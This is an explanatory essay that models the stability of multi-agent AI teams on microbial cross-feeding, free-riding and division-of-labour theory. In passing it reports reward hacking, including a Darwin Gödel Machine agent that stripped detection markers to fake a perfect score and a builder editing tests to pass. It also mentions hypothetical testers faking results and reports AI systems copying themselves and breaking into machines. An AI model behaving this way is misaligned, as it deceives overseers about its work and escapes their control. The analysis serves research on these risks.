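# Stability of division of labour among many interacting AI agents

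## What division of labour, free-riding and dependence mean for microbes and for AI agents

In a division of labour, members of a group do different tasks and each gains from the others' output. A specialist does one task, while a generalist does all the tasks it needs done. Microbiologists have studied such arrangements for decades in bacteria and yeast, where one cell may live partly on what its neighbour releases. Software developers now build arrangements that look similar out of AI agents. An agent here is a language model that has tools, memory and a task, and can act over many steps.

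Two strains of a bacterium can grow together in a flask if each releases the one amino acid that the other cannot make. Neither can grow alone unless someone adds the amino acid it lacks. Each strain is an auxotroph, a microbe that must take a necessary substance from its surroundings. Living on a substance that another microbe releases is called cross-feeding, and it can run one way or, as here, both ways.

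Three AI agents on a software project might divide the work so that a builder writes the code, a tester writes and runs the tests, and a reviewer reads the result and either accepts it or sends it back with comments. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) similarly defines a language-model team as several agents that coordinate by splitting up tasks, taking specialised roles and messaging one another. Several leading AI companies already let users run coding teams of this kind.

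Either group can last in two senses. A group is ecologically stable if it recovers from a change in numbers, such as when half the cells of one strain die or a testing agent crashes. It is evolutionarily stable if it resists invasion, in which a new type grows from very low numbers in a population of another type. A group can be ecologically stable without being evolutionarily stable.

Free-riders can also overrun either group. The amino acids dissolved in the flask are a shared good, which takes resources to produce and which members can use whether or not they helped produce it. A third strain that took up both amino acids and released neither would save those resources and might outgrow the other two. Such a strain is a free-rider, or in most microbiology papers a "cheater", because it uses a shared good without contributing its share of the resources and does better than contributors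 as a result. In the coding team, the free-rider might be a tester that approves code without running anything, uses its budget on work that earns it more credit, and relies on the reviewer to catch the bugs.

The remaining outcome is dependence, where a member can no longer do a necessary task alone. The two strains are already dependent. A builder agent might become dependent too if developers retrained it only on building for a year and it lost the ability to write a decent test. Cooperation between dependent members can last (a pair of auxotrophs can persist for a long time), but a member that cannot work alone will fail if its partner does.

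### When is it really division of labour?

In many groups, members do different things without dividing labour in a strict sense. Giri, Waschina and colleagues (2019) proposed four criteria for division of labour, with a laboratory test for each, in *Defining Division of Labor in Microbial Communities*. The amino-acid pair meets all four, but it is harder to tell whether the coding team does.

The first condition is functional complementarity, which means that each partner must supply something it produces more efficiently than the others do. Researchers can check this in microbes by reading the genomes and measuring what each strain releases. In agents, complementarity is less obvious than the job titles suggest. If the builder, the tester and the reviewer are three copies of one model, each could probably do the others' work. Any complementarity has to come from differences in what each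 copy has read or which tools it has, or from the reviewer not having written the code and so not starting from the builder's assumptions. Without any such difference, the team is only a way to work in parallel.

There must also be a synergistic advantage, so that every partner does better in the group than alone. The laboratory test compares growth in separate cultures with growth in a mixed one. (Giri and colleagues allow an exception within a species, where a cell may do worse itself while its close relatives gain.) The nearest AI counterpart is to remove one role at a time, as *PublicAgent* (2025) did with a team of agents that analyse open data. With OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, the win rates for keeping each agent ran from 92 to 100 per cent, whichever agent was removed. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, they were 57 to 93 per cent for the report-writing agent. These results are good evidence that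 a team needs a role, but they do not show that the agent filling it is better off in the team. It is also unclear what "better off" would mean for an agent that neither grows nor reproduces.

The criterion of negative frequency-dependent selection requires each type to do best when it is rare. In the flask, a rare strain grows fast because the other strain supplies plenty of the amino acid it lacks. Once it becomes common, that amino acid runs short. Experimenters test for this by starting cultures at different ratios and checking whether each type can increase when rare. In a team of AI agents with ten builders and one tester, a second tester presumably adds more than an eleventh builder would. But the ratio changes only if something turns that extra value into more testers, and in most teams a person does this by editing a configuration file.

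The last condition is positive assortment, which means that partners must meet each other, rather than types that take the benefits and give nothing back, more often than they would by chance. Cells achieve this by staying attached, growing side by side, or favouring some partners over others. An operator achieves it automatically by always connecting the same three agents.

These criteria exclude one-way chains. In the mouse gut, *Bacteroides ovatus* breaks down the plant fibre inulin and frees sugars that feed other species, but it is not known to benefit in return, so Giri and colleagues do not count it. They do count a community of five bacterial strains that degrades cellulose and persisted through 20 transfers to fresh medium, because the downstream strains remove products that would otherwise slow the cellulose-degrader. A builder that passes code along and gets no feedback resembles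 the gut chain. Returning failing tests and review comments to the builder makes the exchange two-way.

AI researchers use the phrase much more loosely. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) treats routing, the step that sends each query to a suitable specialist, as a special case of division of labour. Under the same heading it describes Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator assigns work to a web-browsing agent, a file-reading agent, a coder and a terminal operator. These four agents have complementary roles, but the term as used here does not require any of them to gain from the others.

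Division of labour can also lapse when circumstances change. If someone adds both amino acids to the flask, the strains grow independently until the supply runs out. Similarly, a model upgrade could make a coding team's builder good enough at testing to need no tester.

### What corresponds to what

Several writers have matched parts of biology to parts of AI. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) pair heritable characteristics with inherited model or agent configurations, and the reproductive cycle with a cycle of model improvement. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) treats the use of tokens (the word fragments by which providers meter a model's use) as a metabolism with a budget. The table below extends such pairings to shared goods and free-riding. It distinguishes a model's weights (its trained parameters) from its context (the text it is processing),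 because agents can specialise through either.

| In microbes | In AI agents | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrients and space | Compute, token budgets, shared files, a reviewer's time | Reading a file does not use it up, though a bad edit spoils it for everyone |
| Released enzymes and amino acids (shared goods) | Test suites, documentation, accurate reports | Software costs almost nothing to copy once it exists |
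| Reproduction | Copying an agent, retraining on its output, adoption by users, imitation by other agents | These run at very different speeds, and people control most of them |
| Mutation | Changed weights, prompts, memory or tools | Many changes are deliberate |
| Growth rate | Share of instances, tasks or users in the next round | Somebody chooses the measure |
| Loss of a gene | A skill lost in retraining, a tool withdrawn | An operator can often restore it |
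| Staying side by side | Fixed teams, access rights, verifiable identities | An operator can impose it at will |

Some of these weak points are serious enough to change predictions. Copies of one model are nearly identical, and *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), a study of mixed teams, notes that it departs from most earlier work by using different models. Identical members can still specialise. Varahan and Laxman (2021), in *Bend or break*, describe how genetically identical yeast cells do it when glucose is scarce. At first nearly all the cells build up trehalose, a sugar made of two glucose units. Once enough accumulates outside the cells, some switch, apparently at random, to consuming it. This lowers the level, which keeps the remaining cells producing. The switch is reversible and involves no genetic change. Three copies of a model with different prompts are in a similar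 position, except that prompts rather than a falling sugar level keep them in their roles.

The near-identity of agents matters more for invasion. A microbial free-rider usually starts as one mutant among millions of contributors. But if a thousand agents share weights that lead them to skip tests whenever the budget is tight, all of them will skip tests the first time that happens. This free-riding did not start rare and then spread, so a theory about when rare types can spread explains little of it.

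Operators can also redesign a group of agents by deleting a role, changing what earns credit or restoring earlier weights. A bacterium that has lost a gene can recover it only through a rare mutation or from a donor. Dependence may therefore be much easier to reverse in agents, if someone has kept the old version and notices the loss.

Agents can also imitate one another within minutes by reading a message or a log, without any births or deaths. Lo and Zhao's model gives some idea of how much faster this can be than change through births and deaths alone. They calculate how long a population takes, after its environment changes, to remove 99 per cent of the resulting loss in growth. If behaviour is fixed at birth, the better-adapted type must outgrow the rest, which can take arbitrarily long when that type starts out rare. If members also learn and pass on what they learned, the expected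 time is 223 generations when learning closes 1 per cent of the remaining gap per generation, 22 when it closes 10 per cent, and two when it closes 90 per cent. The model suggests that timescales measured in microbial cultures will transfer poorly to AI agents, but its members exchange no goods, so it cannot show whether free-riding spreads.

### Free-riding and the things that look like it

Suppose the team ships a bug that the tests should have caught. If the tester skipped the tests, saved budget by doing so and ended up better off than its teammates, it was free-riding. If the builder edited the tests until they passed, it was reward hacking, which means passing an automated check without doing the work the check was meant to measure. An agent can reward hack without a partner. Lo and Zhao describe a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of agents that rewrite their own code, in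 which one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that evaluators used to detect invented tool use. This gave the developers a false score, but no teammate was worse off.

The tester may have been idle, because no work reached it or because training had led it to contribute almost nothing (a later section covers these "lazy agents"). Idleness is free-riding only if the idle member gains from it relative to the others. It is also possible that no one was shirking and the team failed to coordinate. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found that language-model teams favoured consensus and failed to use their best member's expertise, even when told who the expert was, and that larger teams did worse.

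Inability is another explanation, and *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) isolated it in experiments where agents needed information from one another to finish their tasks. In one condition, software answered every request automatically, so an agent had only to ask and submit, which tested competence. In the other, software made the requests and the agent had only to answer, which tested willingness to help. Several models with poor overall results did almost perfectly with automated answers but gained nothing from automated requests, so they could do the task and were withholding help. But because helping required no sacrifice in this set-up, withholding help saved the agents nothing and was not free-riding by the definition used here.

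Some acts belong in two categories. A tester that fakes a passing result to collect a team bonus is both hacking the check and free-riding on its teammates' work. To sort such cases, it helps to ask whether the act would still benefit the agent if it worked alone, and whether the agent ends up better off than members that contributed.

Giri and colleagues argue that non-producers within one species may be specialists in growth rather than free-riders. When only some cells make an enzyme that slows their own growth, the whole population can grow faster, and the producers are helping close relatives. A growth specialist and a parasite both take without producing, so what an individual cell loses and gains cannot distinguish them. The distinction depends on whether the group does better or worse with non-producers present. Researchers can test this in agents by replacing the non-contributor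 with a contributor and measuring whether the team's total output rises. The result is easier to interpret than kinship between copies of a model.

### Who runs the agents, and when selection acts on them

Whose output counts depends on who owns the agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* is a 2026 call for research proposals, joint with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its funders observe that most current cases are teams of agents working for a single person or organisation (a "principal"), and that ecosystems of agents from many principals are beginning to appear on shared infrastructure. Their grants, of up to $1 million each, are for research on these ecosystems.

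When one operator runs all the agents, it bears the whole loss from a free-riding tester and so has a strong reason to fix the problem. Enforcement, meaning any mechanism that makes free-riding a net loss for the free-rider, can be as simple as an audit followed by removal. When there are many operators, the owner of a free-riding agent keeps the savings while others bear the loss, and nobody may have the authority to remove the agent. Microbial theory about free-riders fits the case of many operators much better.

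Even there it applies only if selection acts on the agents, which requires that they vary, that copies keep the variations, and that some variants spread more than others. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels examined this prospect in a 2026 article in the journal PNAS. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, lists evolutionary searches over prompts and models, and agents that deploy themselves, among the developments pushing AI towards open-ended evolution. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, where people control which systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem" scenario, where evolution runs outside human control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why they don't consider breeding automatically safe: imperfect control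 over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape that control, much as antibiotics select for resistance.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, turn this into a checklist: whether a system can create new instances; whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next; whether anything alters them; whether rewards, users or markets favour some variants; and whether the agents can reach the outside world, for example through browsers or cloud computers. A coding team that restarts every morning from the same files does not meet the persistence condition, so selection cannot accumulate changes. If the operator instead copies forward the memory of whichever agent scored best, selection may favour a tester that skips tests. If the operator scores whole teams and copies the best one, that tester hurts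 its team's chance of being copied.

There is disagreement about how close AI is to the ecosystem scenario. The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks the warning that it is near is overstated. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have broken into other machines to do so. They grant that this is not yet a product of evolution. The dispute matters less for division of labour than it might seem, because milder selection is already under way. The blogger bturtel points out in *Darwin’s LLMs* that developers choose which models to use, copy and modify, and that the most popular models have millions of downloads while others have none. But developers who pick a model for its individual benchmark scores are not selecting for what it contributes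 to a partner.

No published work seems to apply cross-feeding theory directly to AI agents. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, come closest, with a population ecology model in which collaborating agents increase only above a critical number. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* compares a language model that calls a code interpreter to a host cell with mitochondria, but this exchange is between a model and a tool. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* reports a similar comparison, in which humans and AI are the partners that might fuse. The analogy between cross-feeding microbes and teams of agents therefore remains untested. A direct test would use the microbiologists' method. It would start populations of agents at different ratios of contributors to non-contributors, copy agents according to their results, and track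 which type increases when it is rare.

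## Theory: when free-riders can invade a cooperating population

In a population where nearly every member contributes to a shared good, free-riding will spread if a rare free-rider does better than the contributors around it. Likewise, contributing will spread among free-riders if a rare contributor does better than they do. If both types do better when rare, neither can eliminate the other and they coexist. If one type does better whether it is rare or common, it takes over. If each type does worse when rare, whichever one starts out common stays common.

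### The shared-good game

In the simplest version, each contributor gives up c of its own payoff to make one unit of a good, which spreads evenly through a large population. Each member's benefit is proportional to the amount it receives. If a fraction f of the members contribute, a free-rider's payoff is f and a contributor's is f − c. The free-rider is ahead by c whatever f is, so free-riders take over. Everyone then gets nothing, although everyone would get 1 − c if all contributed. This is a many-player prisoner's dilemma.

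Real producers usually keep a private share, e, of the good before others can take any. A contributor then gets e + f(1 − e) − c and a free-rider gets f(1 − e). The difference, e − c, does not depend on f, so the two types never settle into a stable mixture. If e = 0.01, free-riders take over from any starting point when c = 0.02, and contributors do when c = 0.005.

They can settle into one if returns diminish, meaning that the first units of the good help much more than later ones. To include this, raise the amount each member receives to a power a between 0 and 1:

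Contributor's payoff = [e + f(1 − e)]^a − c

Free-rider's payoff = [f(1 − e)]^a

Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden used this form in 2009 to explain why yeast cells that make a sugar-releasing enzyme coexist with cells that don't. A producer captures only about 1 per cent of the sugar it releases, according to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, and the rest diffuses to other cells.

Take e = 0.01 and a = 0.15, which are roughly the values for yeast. When everyone contributes (f = 1), each contributor gets 1 − c, while a rare free-rider gets 0.99^0.15, or 0.9985. The free-rider does better if c is above about 0.0015. When nobody contributes (f = 0), free-riders get nothing, while a rare contributor gets 0.01^0.15 − c, or about 0.50 − c. The contributor does better if c is below about 0.50. Between those two costs each type can invade the other, and the population settles at the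 mixture where their payoffs are equal. Solving for that mixture at several costs gives the following:

| Cost c | Contributors once the population settles | Payoff per member | Payoff if everyone contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 0.005 | 24% | 0.81 | 0.995 |
| 0.02 | 4% | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | none | 0 | 0.40 |

Contributors survive over such a wide range of costs because even a small amount of the good provides a large benefit when the good is scarce. At a = 0.15, 1 per cent of the full supply gives half the full benefit, so a lone contributor can survive on its private share.

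This is a version of the snowdrift game, which *Why humans might help strangers* explains with two drivers stuck on either side of a blocked road. Each wants the other to shovel, but would rather shovel than stay stuck. Some cooperation persists in this game without the outside support, such as repeated meetings or relatedness, that cooperation needs in a prisoner's dilemma.

There may be little cooperation, though. At c = 0.02, each member ends up with 0.62 when they could have had 0.98. If the private share e rises from 1 to 10 per cent at the same cost, contributors settle at 74 per cent instead of 4, and the payoff rises to 0.94. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* lists partial privatisation among the defences that microbes have evolved against free-riders. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies*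 describes yeast producers taking over, coexisting with non-producers or dying out, depending on the cost of the enzyme and how much sugar its producer captures.

The game also assumes that a member either contributes fully or not at all. *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* (Sasaki and Okada, 2015) let contributions vary by degrees and found that contributors and free-riders often merged into a single type. This seems closer to how AI agents behave, since a tester can run all the tests, half of them or just the quick ones. A population of testers might therefore drift towards everyone testing at a mediocre level, with no identifiable free-rider to remove.

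Other assumptions also fit agents poorly. The equilibrium of 4 per cent contributors is 40 million cells in a flask of a billion, but only one agent in a team of 25, and the good disappears if that agent crashes. The formulas also make benefits depend on the fraction who contribute, because more cells use up more sugar. Reading a test suite doesn't use it up, so one tester might serve a thousand agents. Free-riding would then do the group less harm, but the group would rely on very few members. Finally, the game assumes that members with higher payoffs leave more offspring. If an operator keeps the same agents whatever they earn, the free-rider's higher payoff has no effect on the next round.

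### Assortment

The analysis so far assumes that contributors and free-riders have the same mix of neighbours. If contributors instead tend to have more contributing neighbours than free-riders do, which is called assortment, cooperation can survive even when returns are linear.

The condition is easiest to derive for pairs. Suppose a contributor pays c to give its partner a benefit b. Let p be the chance that a contributor's partner also contributes, and q the chance that a free-rider's partner does. The contributor's average payoff is pb − c and the free-rider's is qb. Contributing therefore pays when

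(p − q)b > c

The difference p − q is the relatedness, r, and the condition rb > c is Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. If partners meet at random, p equals q, so r is zero and free-riders always do better than contributors. If contributors meet only contributors and free-riders meet only free-riders, r is 1 and contributors do better whenever b exceeds c. When the benefit is three times the cost, r has to exceed one third for contributors to do better.

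Relatedness in this sense measures how well a member's own behaviour predicts its partner's. The private share works in much the same way, because the part of the good that a producer keeps always goes to a contributor, the producer itself. In the linear game, a member did better by contributing when e > c, which is Hamilton's rule (rb > c) with b = 1 and r = e.

In microbes, assortment arises mostly because cells stay near where they were produced. A cell that divides on a surface leaves its daughters beside it, so a colony founded by a contributor consists largely of contributors. Shaking a liquid culture mixes the cells and destroys this pattern, but founding each new group from very few cells restores it, since a group that starts from one cell contains one type until a mutant appears.

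Theoretical and experimental results differ on whether spatial structure always helps cooperation. In a snowdrift game, where the best reply to a contributor is to free-ride, theoretical work by Hauert and Doebeli suggested that clustering could work against cooperation. *Games microbes play*, an abstract on the yeast work, reports that spatial structure helped cooperation in every case in the experimental version of the game.

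Among copies of one AI model, relatedness (r) depends on how much more often than chance agents work with others of the same variant, not on their shared weights. For example, a careful and a lazy variant of a tester might differ only by a line in their prompts. If the operator builds each team from a single variant, r is 1 and careful testers can do better than lazy ones. If the operator mixes the variants at random, r is 0 and they can't. The operator can set r by choosing how to form teams.

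### Exchange between two partners

In two-way cross-feeding, the benefit of helping must return to the helper through another species. Bull and Harcombe (2009), in *Population Dynamics Constrain the Cooperative Evolution of Cross-Feeding*, concluded that a species would evolve to give such help only under narrow conditions when doing so reduces its own fitness.

Their model has two species, X and Y, growing together in a small patch. The equation for X can be written as

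dX/dt = X · [g + bY/(X + d)] · [1 − (X + Y)/K]

Here g is the rate at which X grows unaided, and b is the help that each Y cell gives, which is divided among the X cells. The constant d keeps each X cell's share finite when X is rare, and K is the total number of cells the patch can hold. Y has an equation of the same form. A species that releases more help grows more slowly unaided.

At low density there are too few partners for help to be worth its cost. At intermediate density, with crowding still negligible, both species end up growing at the same rate:

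½ · [(g_X + g_Y) + √((g_X − g_Y)² + 4·b_X·b_Y)]

The two kinds of help, b_X and b_Y, appear in this rate only multiplied together. If either is zero, the exchange adds nothing to the rate, so a species gets no return from starting to help a partner that gives nothing back. Costly help can therefore evolve only where the partner already gives something for free, such as a waste product. With one of Bull and Harcombe's sets of values, an X that gives up all its unaided growth to help Y raises the pair's growth rate from 0.011 to about 0.017.

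At high density the partners become competitors. Exchange gets them to carrying capacity (K) sooner but does not raise it, so the faster-growing species ends up with a smaller share of the patch than if it had not helped. The intermediate period, when helping is an advantage, can be short. The helper stayed ahead of the non-helper for 425 time units in simulations that started from a density of 1, but was slightly ahead for only 100 in those that started from 0.0001.

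The argument so far compares patches that contain different pairs. If a free-riding version of X gets into a helper's patch, it receives the same help from Y and grows faster than the helper. Y then gets less help from X, and does better by giving up its own help, which slows its growth. Bull and Harcombe therefore recommend that anyone trying to breed cooperation in the laboratory found each colony from one pair, grow the colonies separately, mix them before they are full and start again.

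Estrela and Gudelj (2010), in *Evolution of Cooperative Cross-Feeding Could Be Less Challenging Than Originally Thought*, returned to the same equations without simplifying them for intermediate densities. Some of their results made cooperation look harder. For instance, helping did not always benefit the species that grew more slowly alone, although the simplified equations had implied that it would. But when both species grew slowly alone, and so depended heavily on exchange, helping could benefit the helper even if it gave up as much as 80 per cent of what its partner gained.

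They also added a few free-riders to an established pair, and the free-riders stayed close to their starting numbers. This is weaker evidence for stability than it seems, because in these equations all growth stops when the patch is full, so a newcomer of any type stays rare. A few contributors added to an established population of free-riders also stayed rare. If something kept making room, such as daily dilution of the culture, the free-riders would outgrow the contributors.

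In a second model in the same paper, the two species use separate resources, and free-riders take over only under some shapes of the trade-offs. But the model assumes that a cell that invests more in helping also competes better, partly because the partners it feeds are nearby, so some assortment is already built in.

Many AI systems resemble the full patch because an operator fixes the number of agents. A free-riding variant can spread only when an agent leaves, so its spread depends on how the operator fills the vacancy.

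Whether free-riders can invade also depends on the kind of good. Boza, Barabás and colleagues (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary modelling of microbial syntrophy*, compared the exchange of waste products with the sharing of costly enzymes. In both cases, two species live on separate resources in a well-mixed environment, alongside a mutant that produces nothing for others.

With enzymes, the mutant saves the resources its parent uses for production and still benefits from everyone else's enzyme, so it replaces its parent. The other species then loses its producers in the same way. Both species survive because each has its own food, so the group remains ecologically stable even though its cooperation has collapsed.

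A free-riding mutant fails to invade when the shared product is waste, because a cell has to get rid of its waste anyway and benefits when a partner eats it. *When can syntrophic microbial cooperation win over selfish cheaters?*, the research team's account for general readers, describes this as a private benefit that a free-rider cannot exploit. By contrast, a nutrient that a cell digests may go entirely to other cells.

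Boza and colleagues assume that a mutant which keeps its waste dies at a higher rate, and they note that this assumption, rather than cross-feeding, protects the producers in most of their simulations. The model therefore mainly confirms that members keep doing what is good for them anyway. When both species were allowed to evolve, they came to use each other's waste efficiently only if their initial efficiency was above a certain level; otherwise, the exchange faded away.

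This suggests distinguishing work by AI agents that helps others as a by-product from work done only for others. An agent that keeps notes to track its own work also gives its teammates something to read. A builder also benefits when a reviewer clears a backlog that was delaying the builder's next task. Tests written only for other agents are more like the enzyme, and an agent under pressure to save tokens has a reason to skip them. The comparison does not hold if an operator assigns and pays for the work, because the agent's own interests then need not determine what it does.

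### Tipping points and minimum numbers

Much of the theory of cooperation assumes a constant total population and tracks only the proportion of each type, as *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* points out. A group can also fail because it becomes too small or one partner becomes too rare to recover.

The shared-good game has a tipping point if returns accelerate instead of diminishing. With a = 2 and e and c both at 0.01, contributors do better than free-riders only when they make up more than half the population. They take over if they start above half and disappear if they start below it, so a few extra contributors are likely to change the outcome only when the population starts near that point.

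Gudelj, Kinnersley and colleagues (2016), in *Stability of Cross-Feeding Polymorphisms in Microbial Communities*, found tipping points in a model based on two strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. One strain specialises in glucose and releases acetate, and the other specialises in acetate, though each can use both. When glucose is plentiful, the model can end with either strain alone or with both together. In one pair of simulations, acetate specialists established themselves when they started at 0.33 per cent of the population but died out when they started at 0.32 per cent.

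Most experiments would not detect a difference that small. It may help explain why, in an earlier study, six of twelve *E. coli* populations developed cross-feeding and six did not. The exchange in the model runs one way, so it does not meet the strict definition of division of labour, but other communities can also recover from many small shocks and then collapse after one that looks no different.

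A population of one type can have a threshold too. *Benefit Transfer Loops Turn Cheating into a Scaffold for Microbial Diversity* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) models bacteria that release siderophores, molecules that capture iron so that cells can take it up. In this model, a producer species on its own survives only if it starts with enough cells to build up a useful concentration of siderophores. Ecologists call this an Allee effect.

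Crawley and Tanaka derive a similar threshold for collaborating AI agents. Their growth equation is

τ · dN/dt = N · [k·p(N) − m]

N is the number of agents and τ is the length of one round. In each round, the agents jointly attempt a task and succeed with probability p(N). Success adds k new agents for every existing one, and a fraction m of the existing agents drops out regardless of the outcome. The population grows when p(N) is greater than m/k and shrinks when it is smaller. Because larger groups collaborate more successfully, there is a critical size at which p(N) equals m/k, below which the population shrinks and above which it grows. If agents worked independently, p would not depend on N and there would be no critical size.

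Crawley and Tanaka locate the threshold by assuming that the chance of failure falls as a power of N. In their example, a group of 16 succeeds 10 per cent of the time, but growth requires a success rate of 20 per cent. Each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4 per cent of its current value. The critical size is therefore about 463 agents, so tests on 16 would not reveal it directly.

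The model leaves out free-riders, but they are easy to add. If only half the agents did any of the joint work, the group would need twice as many members, about 926, to reach the same chance of success. So free-riding would raise the minimum viable number even if it never spread.

The equation favours large groups because it assumes that useful work grows in proportion to N, new members never run short of resources, and the proportion that drops out stays constant. In practice, communication can become a bottleneck, and the larger teams in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* did worse than smaller ones. If p(N) levels off below m/k, no group is large enough to grow. An operator can also replace agents that drop out, in which case the size of the group depends on the operator's budget and the equation no longer applies.

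### Communities with many types

Most natural communities have more than two species, and large agent systems may have dozens of roles. Clegg and Gross (2026), in *Generalized modeling reveals stabilizing mechanisms in cross-feeding microbial communities*, looked for features that make large communities stable without specifying exact growth equations. They assumed that a community had some equilibrium, chose at random how strongly each process responds to small changes near that equilibrium, and calculated whether a small disturbance would die away. They repeated this for hundreds of thousands of artificial communities to find which features were associated with stability.

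When types did not limit their own growth, no community with more consumer types than resources was stable, because there were too few independent ways to limit each type's growth. Cross-feeding can raise this limit on the number of types, because each by-product is a potential new resource.

Communities were also more stable when types limited their own growth, when consumers switched towards whatever was abundant, and when supplies came mainly from outside. Feedback loops could destabilise them. If cells release a larger proportion of what they consume as consumption rises, and the by-products eventually turn back into the original food, a small surplus can keep growing. Hierarchical communities, in which by-products only flow downstream, avoided this problem.

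This finding is in tension with the definition of division of labour, which requires benefits to flow both ways. Receiving benefits in return gives each partner a reason to keep contributing, but the resulting feedback can also amplify disturbances. In a team of AI agents, a risky feedback loop might arise if each agent writes longer messages the more it has to read. A cap on message length would be a form of self-limitation, which an operator can impose directly but a microbial community has to evolve or happen to have.

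Clegg and Gross test only whether a community returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance, and a community that fails this test may still persist. In the model in *Cross-feeding yields high-dimensional chaos and coexistence of species beyond exclusion principle* (2026), chemicals leak passively between cells, and more species coexist than the exclusion principle allows, with numbers that fluctuate chaotically. The model also sets a lower limit of 10^−16 so that rare populations never vanish. Real populations have no such limit, and neither do agents, unless someone keeps a saved copy. A role that keeps almost disappearing would be of little use to someone who needs a working tester every day, even if it always came back.

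Shao and colleagues used their siderophore model to study free-riding in 1.5 million simulated communities of 50 species each. Some species produced a siderophore and others did not, and producers differed in how many other species' siderophores they could use. When producers could use more of them, more communities died out entirely, but the surviving communities contained more species.

They explain this by drawing an arrow from each producer to the species that gains most from its siderophore. Following the arrows leads to one of three outcomes. If they end at a species that produces nothing, the community dies out 97 per cent of the time. If they end at a producer that benefits most from its own siderophore, that species survives alone. If they form a circle of two or more species, those species can coexist. The pattern of arrows predicted a community's fate about 80 per cent of the time.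 When species can use many of each other's siderophores, fewer producers benefit most from their own, so in more communities the arrows either end at a non-producer or form a circle.

The title calls this "cheating", but most of the species involved are not free-riders by the definition used here. They make one siderophore and use several others, which is closer to trade. A higher proportion of true non-producers raised the risk of extinction and lowered the number of species in the surviving communities. The gain in diversity appears only in communities that survive, so someone who runs a single community has to accept the higher risk of losing it.

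The journal *eLife* published two reviews with the preprint, and both questioned the paradox. One objection was that the effect might come from lower self-reliance, because in the model a species that can use more foreign siderophores automatically becomes worse at using its own. Shao and colleagues replied with early results from simulations that held self-reliance fixed. Extinction risk and diversity still rose together, but both peaked when species could use about five foreign siderophores.

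The more serious objection was that nobody had shown the circles were evolutionarily stable. A mutant could stop producing and use the saved resources to grow, or it could skip the intermediate species and benefit from one further round the circle. Shao and colleagues are now testing their communities against random mutants. So far no strategy appears to resist every invader, although communities with fluctuating numbers seem to resist invasion better than steady ones.

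Agents could break a circle in the same ways. A builder might learn to read raw test results instead of waiting for the reviewer, which would make the reviewer unnecessary. In the siderophore model, a species' receptors determine whose output it can use and stay fixed throughout a simulation. An agent's access rights also determine whose output it can use, but an operator can change them in seconds, and an agent with permission to edit its own configuration might do so too.

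## Theory: when specialisation pays and when it turns into dependence

Specialisation benefits a group when its members produce more by each concentrating on one task than by splitting their effort. This usually requires increasing returns, meaning that twice the effort on a task gives more than twice the output. But a member that stops doing the other tasks may come to depend on partners that are not always available.

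### Increasing returns

A task with a large set-up cost gives increasing returns, because the first part of the effort produces nothing. In volvocine algae, for example, a cell has to grow to the size of a daughter colony before it can reproduce. Returns also increase when two tasks interfere with each other. In cyanobacteria, photosynthesis releases oxygen, which breaks down the enzymes that convert nitrogen from the air into a usable form. Both examples come from *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups* (Cooper, Frost and colleagues, 2021). AI agents probably face similar effects. An agent may have to read fifty files before it can make one useful edit, and an agent that has just written some code may review it poorly.

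Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort, and an agent's output on a task is its effort raised to the power a. (This a is unrelated to the one in the shared-good game.) The group needs both tasks, so its value is the product of the total outputs on the two tasks. Two generalists who split their effort evenly produce 2(0.5)^a on each task, so their value is 4(0.25)^a. Two specialists produce 1 on each task, so their value is 1. The two arrangements are equal at a = 1. The generalists' value is only 0.5 at a = 1.5 and 1.32 at a = 0.8, so specialists produce more value when a exceeds 1.

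Earlier models by the biologist Richard Michod and others had led to the same condition for cells, with survival and reproduction as the two tasks. Cooper and West (2018) found in *Division of labour and the evolution of extreme specialization* that low conflict within the group usually also helps.

Increasing returns are not the only route, however. Using a method that Rueffler and colleagues published in 2012, Cooper, Frost and colleagues start with a group of cells that all put the same effort into helping. Some cells (helpers) then change their effort by a small amount Δh, and the rest (reproductives) change theirs by Δr. The group's fitness, W, changes by approximately

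W_h·Δh + W_r·Δr + ½·W_hh·Δh² + ½·W_rr·Δr² + W_hr·Δh·Δr

The subscripts mark first and second derivatives. The two linear terms matter when the cells' circumstances already differ. The squared terms favour specialisation when tasks have increasing returns. The final term measures how a change by the helpers alters the value of a change by the reproductives, and it can favour specialisation even if each task has diminishing returns.

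Yanni and colleagues found such a case in 2020, in groups where cells share only with their direct neighbours. Cooper, Frost and colleagues trace it to two causes. In a branching colony, cells with two neighbours receive less help than cells with three, so they lose less by reproducing less and become the helpers. In a filament, every cell has two neighbours, but helpers and reproducing cells can alternate. If output is proportional to effort, alternating is beneficial once helpers pass on more than half of what they make.

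Specialisation can be worthwhile in a well-mixed group for the same reason, but only if helpers pass on more than (n − 1)/n of the good, where n is the group size. In a group of ten, they must pass on more than 90 per cent. Keeping a large share of the good protects contributors from free-riders, but here it makes specialisation less likely.

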